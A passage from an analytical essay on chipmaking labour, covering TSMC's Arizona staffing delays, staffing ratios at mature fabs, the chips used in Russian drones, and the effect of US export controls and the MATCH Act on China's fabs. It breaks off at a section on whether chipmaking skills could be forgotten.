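TSMC had trouble recruiting partly because people with the right skills preferred other employers. Gordon quotes an engineer who wrote on the employer-review site Glassdoor that "twelve-hour days are standard, weekend shifts are common". In Taiwan, TSMC pays more than most employers and can choose from many science and engineering graduates. In America such graduates are scarcer, and competitors such as Intel pay them very well. Liu told shareholders in June 2023 that people who were unwilling to be on duty should not work in the industry, and acknowledged a month later that labour costs abroad were a little higher than TSMC had expected.

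In 2023, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, gave the best-known example of the difference between Taiwan and the United States. He said that if a machine breaks down at 1 a.m., it will be fixed by 2 a.m. in Taiwan, but in the United States the repair will wait until morning. That delay is expensive when the machine is as productive as an EUV scanner.

But instead of calling engineers in from home at night, a fab can put enough people on the night shift, as TSMC Arizona already does with its process technicians. Covering every speciality overnight would let TSMC ask less of each engineer, but it would have to hire more people, so Chang's comparison is partly about money.

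Management also caused friction. Rest of World spoke to more than 20 current and former employees and described a company struggling to reconcile Taiwanese and American ways of working. According to Gordon, American trainees in Taiwan clashed with veteran staff over their top-down style. Castanares told Axios that TSMC expects employees everywhere to strive for perfection, stay humble and put the company first, and conceded that this does not suit everyone. If trained employees leave over such conflicts, their employer has to train replacements, which is expensive when training takes a year or more.

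An employee discrimination suit against TSMC, filed in August 2024, became a class action with 13 plaintiffs that November, according to Taipei Times (2024). The plaintiffs accuse the company of favouring East Asian workers, particularly those of Taiwanese or Chinese origin. TSMC declined to comment. The suit later grew to 28 plaintiffs, according to PhoneArena's *TSMC's fab in Phoenix is a hostile work environment*. One plaintiff, the fire safety expert David Amiri, says managers accused him of creating problems when he pointed out hazards.

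In February 2025, a lawsuit against TSMC in a federal court in California included claims about hiring, promotion and a hostile workplace, according to Midpage's *Howington v. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co., Ltd* (2025). No verdict or settlement appears to have become public since. In April 2026, a former software engineer filed a separate suit in Washington state alleging discrimination against women across TSMC's American operations, according to HCAMag's *TSMC faces class action alleging systemic gender discrimination across US*.

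If a court upheld the claims about hiring and promotion, it would seem that TSMC partly created its own need for Taiwanese staff by passing over Americans who could do the work. That would apply mainly to the people who run the fab, because the installers Liu lacked in 2023 worked largely for contractors and suppliers.

### Subsidies, visas and weak demand

TSMC also had reasons to complain about a shortage whether or not it was severe. In July 2023 it wanted visas for its specialists. It also hoped for about $15 billion in government support, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gordon, and was uneasy about conditions such as sharing profits. Liu told investors on the July call that TSMC was trying to get "the maximum government subsidy". A public warning that the project was running late would have strengthened its position in both negotiations.

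Demand for chips was also weak. TSMC expected its 2023 sales to fall by about 10%, so it had less reason to hurry. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the delay would push some spending, though not a large part, into later years.

These motives explain the second fab's delay better than the first's. Liu openly linked the second delay to incentives and customers. For the first, TSMC named a particular stage of the work and sent people to help with it, which would have been odd if the shortage had been only a bargaining position. The company could still have exaggerated how long the delay would last.

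The effect of permits and regulation is harder to assess. Pan and Huang of Taiwan's Central News Agency reported in May 2026 that TSMC faced labour shortages, trouble getting visas for foreign hires, and complex state rules on the environment and electricity use. These rules could slow future fabs, but Liu did not blame them for the delays of 2023 and 2024.

### Forecasts of a national shortage

Discussions of Arizona's staffing problems often include much larger national figures. In the most quoted, from 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the consultancy Oxford Economics projected a shortfall of 67,000 workers by 2030. They estimated that the industry would add 115,000 jobs and compared this with the number of qualified people American colleges and training programmes would supply at current rates, an implied 48,000.

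A shortfall calculated this way is very sensitive to the forecast of new jobs. Karsten and Koslosky list two other forecasts for 2032: 120,000 jobs, from a plan known as NSER, and 70,000, from the US government's Bureau of Industry and Security. With a supply of 48,000 workers, the shortfalls would be 72,000 and 22,000. Lowering the jobs forecast by 39%, from 115,000 to 70,000, cuts the shortfall by 67%. The comparison is rough because the forecasts cover different periods and may define the industry differently. Readers may also mistake a forecast of 120,000 new jobs for a shortage of 120,000 workers.

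The Semiconductor Industry Association represents chip companies, which benefit from public money for training and from easier immigration. Its estimate may still be right, but the method assumes that companies will build what they have announced and that training will not expand to meet demand. Companies can raise pay, train people themselves, hire from abroad or build later, and TSMC did at least the last three in Arizona. A forecast from 2023 also could not have accounted for how much AI has improved since then.

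The industry's measured shortage was smaller, at around 13,000 workers in 2022, including 7,000 engineers and 4,000 technicians and tradespeople, according to Karsten and Koslosky. That is about 4% of the 345,000 people it employed in 2023. Participants in their 2025 workshop worried more about the supply of engineers and scientists with advanced degrees than about technicians, whom community colleges can train fairly quickly. Foreign students earned six in ten of the advanced degrees in relevant subjects at American universities in 2024, so immigration rules directly affect that supply.

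No one could have predicted the 2023 delay from these totals. TSMC needed a few hundred people with a particular kind of experience in one city at one stage of a project. A national surplus or shortage of engineers would not have determined whether TSMC could find them.

### What Phoenix still gets from Taiwan

TSMC's Phoenix fabs still depend on Taiwan for new processes. TSMC was making 3-nanometre chips in volume in Taiwan by July 2023, at least four years before the second Arizona fab is due to do so. It planned to start 2-nanometre production in Taiwan in 2025, and is aiming to start it in Phoenix around the end of the decade. By the time a process reaches Arizona, engineers in Taiwan have had years to find and correct its faults. The research centre that TSMC plans to build in Phoenix may eventually reduce this dependence.

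The people in Phoenix can therefore run and repair a leading-edge fab, at least with help, but there is less evidence that they could develop the next generation of chips. Even to get a copied process running, TSMC needed about four and a half years from its announcement, a working fab to train recruits in, and hundreds of experienced employees who agreed to move. A government trying to replace an uncooperative workforce at an existing fab could skip construction, but it would still have to find experienced people willing to work. Training newcomers for a year or more would also be much harder if the only people able to teach them were refusing to work.

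## Older-generation fabs and the chips inside weapons

Most of the chips in a missile or a small drone come from older processes than those at TSMC's Phoenix fabs, which make some of the world's most advanced chips. Companies generally announce fewer jobs per wafer for fabs that run mature nodes (28 nanometres and above) than for leading-edge fabs, though these figures are rough and overstate the gap. Mature chips are enough to fly a weapon to its target, but drones that recognise targets by themselves have used 16- and 8-nanometre processors, which Russia cannot make and has had to import.

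### Jobs per thousand wafers

Chipmakers rarely publish staffing ratios, but many announce both the jobs and the capacity they expect. TSMC's *JASM Set to Expand in Kumamoto Japan* gives both figures for two fabs that the company owns jointly with Sony, Denso and Toyota. TSMC is also building a fab in Dresden with three European partners. It has a planned capacity of 40,000 wafers a month and a planned workforce of about 2,000, according to the Dutch chipmaker NXP, one of the partners.

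The oldest plant in the comparison is Fab 25 in Austin, Texas. SkyWater, an American contract chipmaker, bought it from Germany's Infineon and took on its roughly 1,000 employees (SkyWater, 2025). The leading-edge figures come from TSMC's plan, announced in 2022, to make more than 600,000 wafers a year at its first two Phoenix fabs. The table also includes the GlobalFoundries fab in Dresden. The last column adjusts for wafer size, because a 200 mm wafer has 44% of the area of a 300 mm one.

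| Site | Wafer size | Nodes | Jobs | Wafers a month | Jobs per 1,000 wafers a month | Adjusted to 300 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix (2022 plan) | 300 mm | 4 and 3 nm | 4,500 | 50,000 | 90 | 90 |
| TSMC joint venture, Dresden (plan) | 300 mm | 28 to 12 nm | 2,000 | 40,000 | 50 | 50 |
| GlobalFoundries, Dresden | 300 mm | mostly 55 to 22 nm | 3,200 | 70,800 | 45 | 45 |
| TSMC joint venture, Kumamoto (2024 plan) | 300 mm | 40 to 6 nm | 3,400 | 100,000 | 34 | 34 |
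| SkyWater, Austin | 200 mm | 130 to 65 nm | 1,000 | 33,300 | 30 | 68 |

Fab 25 has the lowest ratio per wafer but the second highest after the adjustment. Kumamoto has the lowest adjusted ratio even though its plan includes 6-nanometre chips, so the node alone can't explain the differences. Kumamoto is also the largest site, and a large site can spread its specialists over more wafers.

The job figures are uncertain. The US government's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (NIST, 2024) estimated that the first three Phoenix fabs would need 3,250 people to operate, little more than half of the 6,000 that TSMC expected. Using the lower figure would cut the Phoenix ratio from 90 to 49, about the same as Dresden's. The government estimate was probably too low, since the first fab alone had 3,000 employees when it began production.

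Wafers also differ in how much work they take. SkyWater (2022) gave the monthly capacity of its Minnesota plant as either 10,000 wafers of complex circuits or 50,000 of simple power transistors. That fivefold range is wider than the range in the table. Many mature wafers also need far fewer steps than leading-edge ones, so the Phoenix fabs may not need more people per step than the others.

### Operators and engineers

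Old 200 mm plants may employ more operators to carry and load wafers than leading-edge plants, which may employ more engineers. Fab 25's adjusted ratio is consistent with older plants employing more operators, but SkyWater does not say how many of its employees are operators.

An old plant can also automate. Infineon's 20-year-old fab in Dresden had automated 92% of its processes by 2022, according to the City of Dresden's *Semiconductor technology 4.0* (2022). It had more than 200 robots, most of them on tracks, and about half loaded and unloaded the machines. The site still had about 2,000 staff.

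Infineon opened another fab there in July 2026, which is doubling the site's capacity and creating 1,000 jobs, according to Silicon Saxony's *Infineon* (2026). Infineon put the existing workforce at around 3,500, so staff numbers are due to rise by about 29%, much less than capacity. This doesn't mean that a separate new fab would need so few people, because some of the 3,500 develop products and technology, and the new fab can share departments with the old one.

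Larger wafers save labour too. A 300 mm wafer has four times the area of a 150 mm wafer, so each trip and each loading of a machine handles four times as much silicon. Texas Instruments began laying off workers at its 150 mm plants two months before it opened its 300 mm fab in Sherman, Texas, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Texas Instruments fab will pump out tens of millions of chips*.

Texas Instruments' *Sherman, Texas* describes plans for four fabs with 3,000 employees and a $40 billion investment. That is 750 people per fab, the same number the company expected to employ at its 1993 plant. But it is only 75 people per billion dollars invested, at most a tenth of the 1993 plant's ratio. The table omits Sherman because the company gives the site's output in chips rather than wafers.

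The evidence is weaker for the second half of the pattern, that leading-edge fabs employ more engineers. TSMC has a somewhat larger share of graduates than GlobalFoundries' mature fab in Dresden, but TSMC's total includes researchers and head office staff. Fabs abroad that copy a process from Taiwan also leave much of the engineering to colleagues there, who aren't counted in the local job figures.

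### Bosch Dresden

Bosch, the German car-parts maker, opened a 300 mm fab in Dresden in 2021 for chips with features down to 65 nanometres. In *Bosch Dresden*, Krause (2021) summed up the plan as "no direct labor, full automation". Direct labour means work on the product itself, such as moving wafers or running a machine. Bosch hoped that better use of data would make up for the plant's small size, since larger competitors can spread their costs over more wafers.

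The cleanroom has roughly 100 machines, and Bosch can record up to 1,000 streams of data from each. Nobody carries the wafers, and software schedules them through several hundred steps. The software also looks for patterns of defects and predicts when a machine will need maintenance. Bosch planned to refine its run-to-run control in stages until the system adjusted the settings for each wafer separately.

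Bosch still planned to employ up to 700 people. It had about 380 in July 2022 and 480 in August 2023, according to Bosch's *300 milimeters wafer fab in Dresden*. The 2023 figure was nearly five people per machine while production was still growing, and 700 would be seven per machine. Even then, fewer than two people per machine would be on duty at a time, because the staff are spread over all shifts, and many of them work in offices.

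These employees plan and monitor production, change the processes, analyse data and maintain the machines, the German broadcaster DW reported. Bosch was looking for mathematicians and software engineers as well as process and maintenance engineers, so automation had created some of the jobs. Bosch has not published its wafer capacity, so it is impossible to calculate whether it needs fewer people per wafer than its competitors.

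The fab also depended on specialists from its equipment suppliers. Many of the main suppliers were outside the European Union, and Covid travel restrictions threatened to keep their specialists away while Bosch was getting the machines to work. Bosch tested headsets that let a remote expert see what someone in the plant was looking at and guide the work.

Bosch plans to start making motion and pressure sensors on 300 mm wafers at the plant in 2027, a year later than it first intended. It will also make more chips for other companies, according to Semiconductor Today's *Bosch to form dedicated semiconductor division, targeting growth in new markets*. Both changes will bring new work for its process engineers.

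### What is inside a missile or drone

Mature fabs supply the arms industry. Infineon (2025) lists defence among the uses for the kinds of chips Fab 25 makes. According to NIST's *SkyWater Technology (Minnesota)*, SkyWater's Minnesota plant makes chips at 90 nanometres and above and has aerospace and defence customers.

Many of the parts found in captured weapons are ordinary. For *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems. They found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components, most of them from American companies. Only about 80 were under American export controls. Many of the others also go into cars, factory equipment or household appliances.

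| Part | Job in the weapon | Typical node |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontrollers | Read the sensors and control the fins or motors | 180 to 40 nm (90 nm for the STM32F4, common in small drones) |
| Power chips | Regulate voltage and drive motors | Usually 90 nm or larger |
| Radio and satellite-navigation chips | Communicate and find the weapon's position | Often 180 to 28 nm |
| Motion sensors | Measure acceleration and rotation | Moving parts a few micrometres wide |
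| Programmable logic chips | Process radar, radio or camera signals | Varies (28 nm for one widely used family) |
| AI processors | Recognise objects in video | 16 nm (Nvidia Jetson TX2) and 8 nm (Jetson Orin) |

A weapon can fly a long way without newer chips. The American Tomahawk cruise missile entered service in the 1980s, when the most advanced chips had features of about a micrometre or more. Some versions could correct their course by comparing a camera image with a stored picture of the ground. But matching a known scene takes far less computing than finding a vehicle that may appear anywhere, at any angle and partly behind a tree.

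Drones built for the harder task carry better processors. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reported in 2023 that Russia's Lancet attack drone contained a Jetson TX2, a small computer that Nvidia sells for robots and cameras. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described another Russian drone, the V2U, which used AI to search for and select targets. Its computer was built around a Jetson Orin.

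### How new the chips have to be

These processors are newer than a typical microcontroller, but neither is made on a leading-edge process. TSMC's Dresden fab is due to run a 16-nanometre process of the same generation as the Jetson TX2's. Even a 28-nanometre process may be enough. Google's first chip for running neural networks, which it began using in 2015, was a 28-nanometre design that could do 92 trillion simple operations a second on about 40 watts. A drone with such a chip would need a bigger battery or a simpler neural network than one with a Jetson Orin.

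The penalty is much larger at 90 nanometres. If a circuit's area grows with the square of the node, a 28-nanometre design takes up about ten times as much silicon at 90 nanometres and uses more power. This matters less for a surveillance system than for a drone, because surveillance cameras can send video to a building with plenty of room and electricity.

Training the recognition model takes far more computing than running it. Developers usually train large models on data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100, which TSMC makes with a process from its 5-nanometre generation. They can then copy the finished model onto any number of drones. A ruler would therefore need leading-edge chips, either new or already in stock, to develop new models, but would not need an additional leading-edge chip for each weapon.

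Even a large drone force would use few wafers. If each drone needs one recognition chip of 1.5 square centimetres, about 417 chips fit on a 300 mm wafer. At a density of 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, about 86% of them, or roughly 360, would work. A million drones a year would take about 2,800 wafers, or 230 a month. At the staffing ratio planned for TSMC's Dresden fab, that is the work of 12 people.

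Twelve people could not run a fab, because they could fill fewer than three posts around the clock. Even a fab that makes few wafers needs someone who understands each kind of machine. IBM trained 135 people just for its small SWIFT line. The number of people a ruler would depend on for weapon chips is therefore set mostly by the smallest crew that can keep a fab working, and has little to do with how many weapons the ruler wants. The size of that crew can't be worked out from jobs-per-wafer figures for large plants.

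### Russia's fabs and its imports

Russia is the closest real example of a military power with only old fabs. Its largest chipmaker, Mikron, near Moscow, mainly makes chips at 180 to 90 nanometres and has done some work at 65. Russian companies designed more advanced processors, including the 28-nanometre Baikal-M, but relied on TSMC to manufacture them. TSMC stopped supplying Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

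Baikal then tried to have processors packaged in Russia. Packaging means mounting a finished chip in a case and connecting it to the case's contacts. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in March 2024 that about half of the processors were defective. An industry source blamed badly adjusted equipment and a shortage of skilled staff. Packaging is much simpler than making the chip, but buying the machines was not enough to do it well.

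Russia supplied its weapons factories mostly through imports. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, estimated that Russian imports of goods important for the war were only 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates handled many of these goods, including Western brands whose makers had stopped selling to Russia.

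Mikron's process nodes are advanced enough to make many of the microcontrollers and power chips in these weapons, but the variety of chips is a bigger obstacle. The KSE Institute counted about 2,800 foreign components in captured Russian equipment. Every replacement chip needs its own design, masks and tests, and some also need new process steps. A fab that runs its existing processes reliably may still lack the engineers to add hundreds of products.

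Russia is an imperfect test because it could still import chips. The Soviet Union built missiles with chips from its own factories, many of them copies of Western designs, and Russia might have gone back to simpler weapons if foreign parts had run out. The case is stronger for AI processors, because both the Lancet and the V2U used Nvidia modules and Russia had no fab that could make an equivalent.

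Imports also change whose cooperation a ruler needs. The Jetson TX2's processor came from a TSMC fab in Taiwan and the Orin's from a Samsung fab in South Korea. Workers there had no practical way to know that a particular chip would end up in a Russian drone. They could have withheld the chips from Russia only by refusing to make them for everyone.

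## China's fabs after foreign engineers were withdrawn

In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting China's most advanced fabs without a licence, and within days American toolmakers began pulling their engineers out of the memory maker YMTC. YMTC and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, both kept working and later introduced more advanced chips. The effect of losing the engineers is hard to isolate, however, because the same rule also restricted machines and parts, and Dutch and Japanese companies could still service many tools. A bill that Congress may soon pass would restrict that service too.

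### Whom the rule covered

Earlier American rules barred citizens from helping foreign nuclear or missile programmes, but generally only if they knew their work contributed to one. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China's sharing of technology between civilian and military industry made this hard to know. From 12 October 2022, "U.S. persons" therefore needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China even if they could not tell who would use the chips.

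US persons include citizens, green card holders, American companies and anyone in the United States. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the rule applied to citizens wherever they were. An American engineer needed a licence even after years of working in Wuhan, while a Dutch colleague did not.

The rule counted three main activities as support: sending equipment or other items to a covered fab, arranging for someone else to send them, and servicing them there. These restrictions applied to items outside American export law, such as some foreign-made machines. Another part of the rule covered items subject to that law, including American parts and technology. An American without a licence therefore could not repair a Japanese etcher in a covered fab or supply an American part for it.

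The rule targeted fabs making advanced chips. For processors and other logic chips, the threshold was the 16- or 14-nanometre generation, according to the National Law Review. For flash memory, which stores data in stacked layers of cells, it was 128 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. The US government would refuse licences for Chinese-owned fabs by default, but would judge applications for fabs owned by American or allied companies case by case.

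The US government expected the restriction on US persons to produce only five extra licence applications a year. That estimate is a poor guide to how many people the restriction affected, since a company that expects a refusal has little reason to apply. In October 2023 the government exempted most Americans employed by companies based in the United States or allied countries, so the restriction now falls mainly on those who work for Chinese companies. American toolmakers still need licences for the parts and technology they supply.

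### The first weeks

ASML at first went further than the rule required. It told its US employees, including green card holders, to stop serving all customers in China while it worked out which fabs were affected, according to the South China Morning Post.

The American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had started or were preparing to withdraw staff from YMTC by mid-October, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. KLA and Lam also stopped supporting the tools YMTC already had and paused installing new ones, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Plans Tailored Controls on China*. YMTC thus lost KLA's help with inspecting and measuring its chips, and Lam's help with etching the deep, narrow holes that run through all the layers of a flash memory chip.

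Some Americans worked for the Chinese companies themselves. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Employees of YMTC, the memory maker CXMT and two other organisations reportedly resigned one after another, according to IDTechEx's *The Impact of Newly Added US Sanctions on the Chinese Semiconductor Sector*. None of these reports gives the total number who left.

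Toolmakers lost business too. Applied Materials expected the rules to reduce its sales for the quarter by about $400 million, or 6%, to $6.4 billion, according to S&P Global. Intel, by contrast, received permission to keep making memory chips at its Dalian fab for another year.

### Engineers, machines and parts

YMTC faced four American measures in just over two months.

| Date in 2022 | Measure | What it restricted |
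|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Controls on chipmaking equipment | Machines, parts, software and technology |
| 7 October | Unverified List | Licence exemptions for American goods |
| 12 October | Restriction on US persons | Work by American engineers and managers |
| December | Entity List | Nearly all goods and technology under American export law |

Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) describes the Unverified List, which names companies whose use of American goods the US government has been unable to check.

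Either the licence requirement or the loss of engineers could have paused the installations. YMTC could not get a new American machine without a licence, and if one had already arrived, the people who knew how to install it had left. For tools already running, the timing of any problems would be a clue to their cause. Losing expert help affects a fab the first time a tool develops a fault its own staff cannot solve, while a stock of spare parts can last for weeks or months. YMTC has not published the downtime or output figures that would show whether a lack of experts or a lack of parts hurt it first.

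Early in 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that YMTC planned to lay off up to 10% of its workforce. A company held back mainly by a shortage of people would be unlikely to do that, so the plan suggests its expansion depended more on machines. This evidence is weak because memory prices were falling and other memory makers were cutting costs. YMTC could also have had too many employees overall while still lacking people who understood a particular etcher.

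Isolating the effect of losing foreign engineers would require a fab that lost them but could still buy every machine and part. YMTC lost many of its foreign engineers and much of its access to machines and parts, while Intel's Dalian fab kept both.

### YMTC and SMIC after 2022

TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out how they work, found a 232-layer YMTC memory chip in a product on sale in late 2022. YMTC must have developed that chip before the American engineers left. In early 2025 TechInsights found a newer YMTC chip with 294 layers in total. YMTC had therefore kept enough of its tools running to introduce another generation, though it hasn't disclosed who serviced the American-made tools. A chip on sale doesn't show how many wafers YMTC scrapped to make it.

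SMIC had more time to prepare, because the United States had restricted its access to equipment for the most advanced chips since December 2020. By July 2022, before the rule on US persons, TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. In 2023 it found a much more complex one in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. In December 2025 it identified a further SMIC process in another Huawei phone, which packed circuits more tightly than SMIC's 7-nanometre process but less tightly than TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

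TSMC began mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and 5-nanometre chips in 2020. SMIC was therefore at most four years behind at 7 nanometres, but it had not fully matched TSMC's 5-nanometre chips five years after their mass production began.

SMIC probably fell further behind mainly because it lacked EUV scanners, rather than because it lost American staff. ASML has never shipped an EUV scanner to China, so SMIC has to use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. To print patterns finer than one exposure allows, a fab exposes the same layer several times. If a layer needs four exposures instead of one, a scanner can process only a quarter as many wafers for that layer. Each exposure also has to line up with the others, and the extra deposition and etching steps need their own recipes, so SMIC needs more process engineers than it would with EUV.

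SMIC also kept some foreign help. Allied companies could still sell and service equipment that American companies could not, according to the office of Senator Andy Kim, one of the senators trying to stop those sales and services. SMIC's record since 2022 therefore shows what an advanced fab can do with fewer American engineers, a large Chinese workforce and continued service from other countries.

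### Hiring people who already knew

SMIC was recruiting foreign expertise long before 2022. Liang Mong-song, its co-chief executive since 2017, had been a senior researcher at TSMC and then worked for Samsung.

Taiwan and South Korea have tried to stop such transfers. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators accused SMIC of hiring engineers on the island through a company that posed as a Samoan investor. They were investigating 11 Chinese companies, including SMIC. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory technology to CXMT. They alleged that a former Samsung researcher had copied details of hundreds of process steps by hand. If that is true, CXMT obtained the written instructions along with someone who knew how to use them.

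In China's most ambitious project of this kind, a team of former ASML engineers built a prototype EUV machine by reverse-engineering the Dutch company's machines in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, Reuters (2025) reported in December 2025. The prototype was finished in early 2025 and fills almost an entire factory floor. Recruits received signing bonuses of several hundred thousand dollars. The project also trained about 100 recent graduates, who took apart and reassembled components from lithography machines while a camera at each desk recorded their work.

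Jacobs wrote in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that the prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. Notebookcheck's *China successfully develops EUV machine prototype* gave 2028 or 2030 as the likely date for mass-producing chips with it. In July 2026 Reuters still considered the machine years from production. Besides EUV light, a fab needs mirrors that preserve the pattern and a machine that works nearly all the time.

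### China's own DUV scanners

China is closer to making its own DUV scanners. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that Aishengna, a state-owned Shanghai company, has begun producing immersion machines. It planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong were due to receive the first ones. By comparison, ASML sold more than 100 immersion scanners in 2024.

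Potkin's source said the Chinese machines were far from matching ASML's and expected them to need further testing. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that a fab needs a scanner that stays fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafer runs. A handful of machines is not yet enough to establish that. Aishengna will also need its own service engineers.

Aishengna's history shows how China has concentrated its experts. The company was founded in August 2023, ten months after the American rule, with registered capital of about $1 billion. It took over teams from two existing lithography companies, so much of its knowledge is older than the company.

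### The fight over servicing

A US bill, the MATCH Act, would make it harder for Chinese fabs to get help from other countries. It was introduced in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, and the foreign affairs committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that the original bill gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls and named five Chinese companies as restricted. Senator Kim's office lists them as SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Hua Hong and Huawei.

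Servicing here means repairs, software updates and training, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026). Lawmakers have softened this part of the bill. A March draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), asked allies to refuse all licences for servicing at the listed fabs. The committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), required licences but did not prescribe that they all be refused. It also gave allies 240 days and would expire after five years.

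If allies did not comply, the committee's version would let the United States restrict the American components in their machines. It mentions DUV light sources as a possible target, which could affect ASML because its American subsidiary Cymer makes them.

By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The negotiated version again gives allies 150 days. It would require ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools in China, whereas earlier proposals would have banned the work.

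That difference may turn out to be small, because the 2022 rule was also a licence requirement and toolmakers still withdrew their staff within days. The effect will depend on how many licences the US government grants and how quickly, since a licence that takes two months is of little use to a fab with a broken scanner.

The Netherlands has restricted exports of some DUV machines since 2023 and added more models in 2024, but it objects to the United States making the decision. The Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, has announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk,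 according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

### Switching machines off from a distance

A toolmaker might also be able to stop a machine without withdrawing its engineers. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and that ASML had reassured Dutch officials of this. The report concerned machines China might capture, as it has no commercial EUV scanners of its own. ASML has not disclosed whether it could also disable the DUV machines it has sold to Chinese fabs.

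A fab could try to protect itself from being disabled remotely by cutting a machine's connection to the outside, but it would then lose remote diagnosis. A few people at the toolmaker might be enough to disable a machine, whereas denying service works only if nearly everyone able to repair it stays away. A government or a company's management would probably make the decision in either case. American engineers left YMTC in 2022 because the law required it, so their departure is not evidence that chip workers would choose on their own to stop working.

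### Delay or substitution

Supporters of tighter controls expect them to hold China back for years. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, claimed in April that China could not make its own chips without the restricted tools and probably would not be able to "for years to come", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. This is wrong as a claim about all chips, because SMIC and others already make them in large numbers, but it is more plausible for leading-edge chips. SMIC's growing lag behind TSMC and the slow progress of the EUV prototype both fit a delay of several years.

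ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales pushes Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. ASML has an obvious interest in this view, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, but the mechanism is real. A fab that can buy the best foreign scanner has little reason to risk its wafers on a worse local machine. Once the fab cannot count on getting the foreign scanner, the local toolmaker gets a customer and, just as important, a production line on which to find its machine's faults.

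The timing supports Dassen's argument less than it seems to. Aishengna was founded after the 2022 rule, but the Shenzhen prototype came out of a government effort that Reuters traced back six years, to about 2019. China wanted its own tools anyway, and nobody can know how fast it would have built them without the restrictions.

Losing foreign suppliers can set a fab back years at the leading edge while also giving local toolmakers the business they need to catch up. It is still unclear how much of that delay comes from losing people, but their loss evidently did not stop YMTC or SMIC, which had thousands of Chinese employees who kept working. Where China lacked expertise, as with EUV light, it paid former ASML engineers to provide it.

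## Whether chipmaking could be forgotten: the comparison with nuclear weapons

China could hire former ASML engineers, but if the last people with a skill retire without training successors, a society may be unable to use it again even though the documents survive. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" in this way. The United States later spent years relearning how to make a warhead material it had stopped producing, and eventually succeeded. Chipmaking in general would be far harder to forget because so many companies do it, but a single leading-edge process is more vulnerable.

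### Knowledge missing from the instructions

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how they do it. Polanyi also used the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by steering towards the side on which the bicycle is tipping. In modern notation, the curve needs a radius of

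r = v² / (g × tan θ)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of lean. At half the speed, the same lean requires a curve with a quarter of the radius. Few cyclists know this formula, and learning it would not stop a beginner from falling off.

The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar gap between instructions and skill among laser physicists. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) covers seven British laboratories that had built or were building a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone. The successful laboratories had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked at one.

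Even a visit often wasn't enough, because the laboratories with working lasers did not know which features mattered. One laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer that physicists then considered insignificant. Another laboratory gave its visitors equations for the shape of the electrodes and left them thinking that the shape had to be very exact. One British group found such electrodes impossible to make. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group had used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

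Secrecy explains some of the failures. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always contained enough to prove that it had built the laser, but never enough for anyone else to build one. But secrecy can't explain why the builders misunderstood their own device. Once people had built the simpler version of the laser, they could make another in a few days.

A later case took much longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) reports that Western scientists had only just repeated 20-year-old Russian measurements of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy. Collins attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

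### The argument for uninvention

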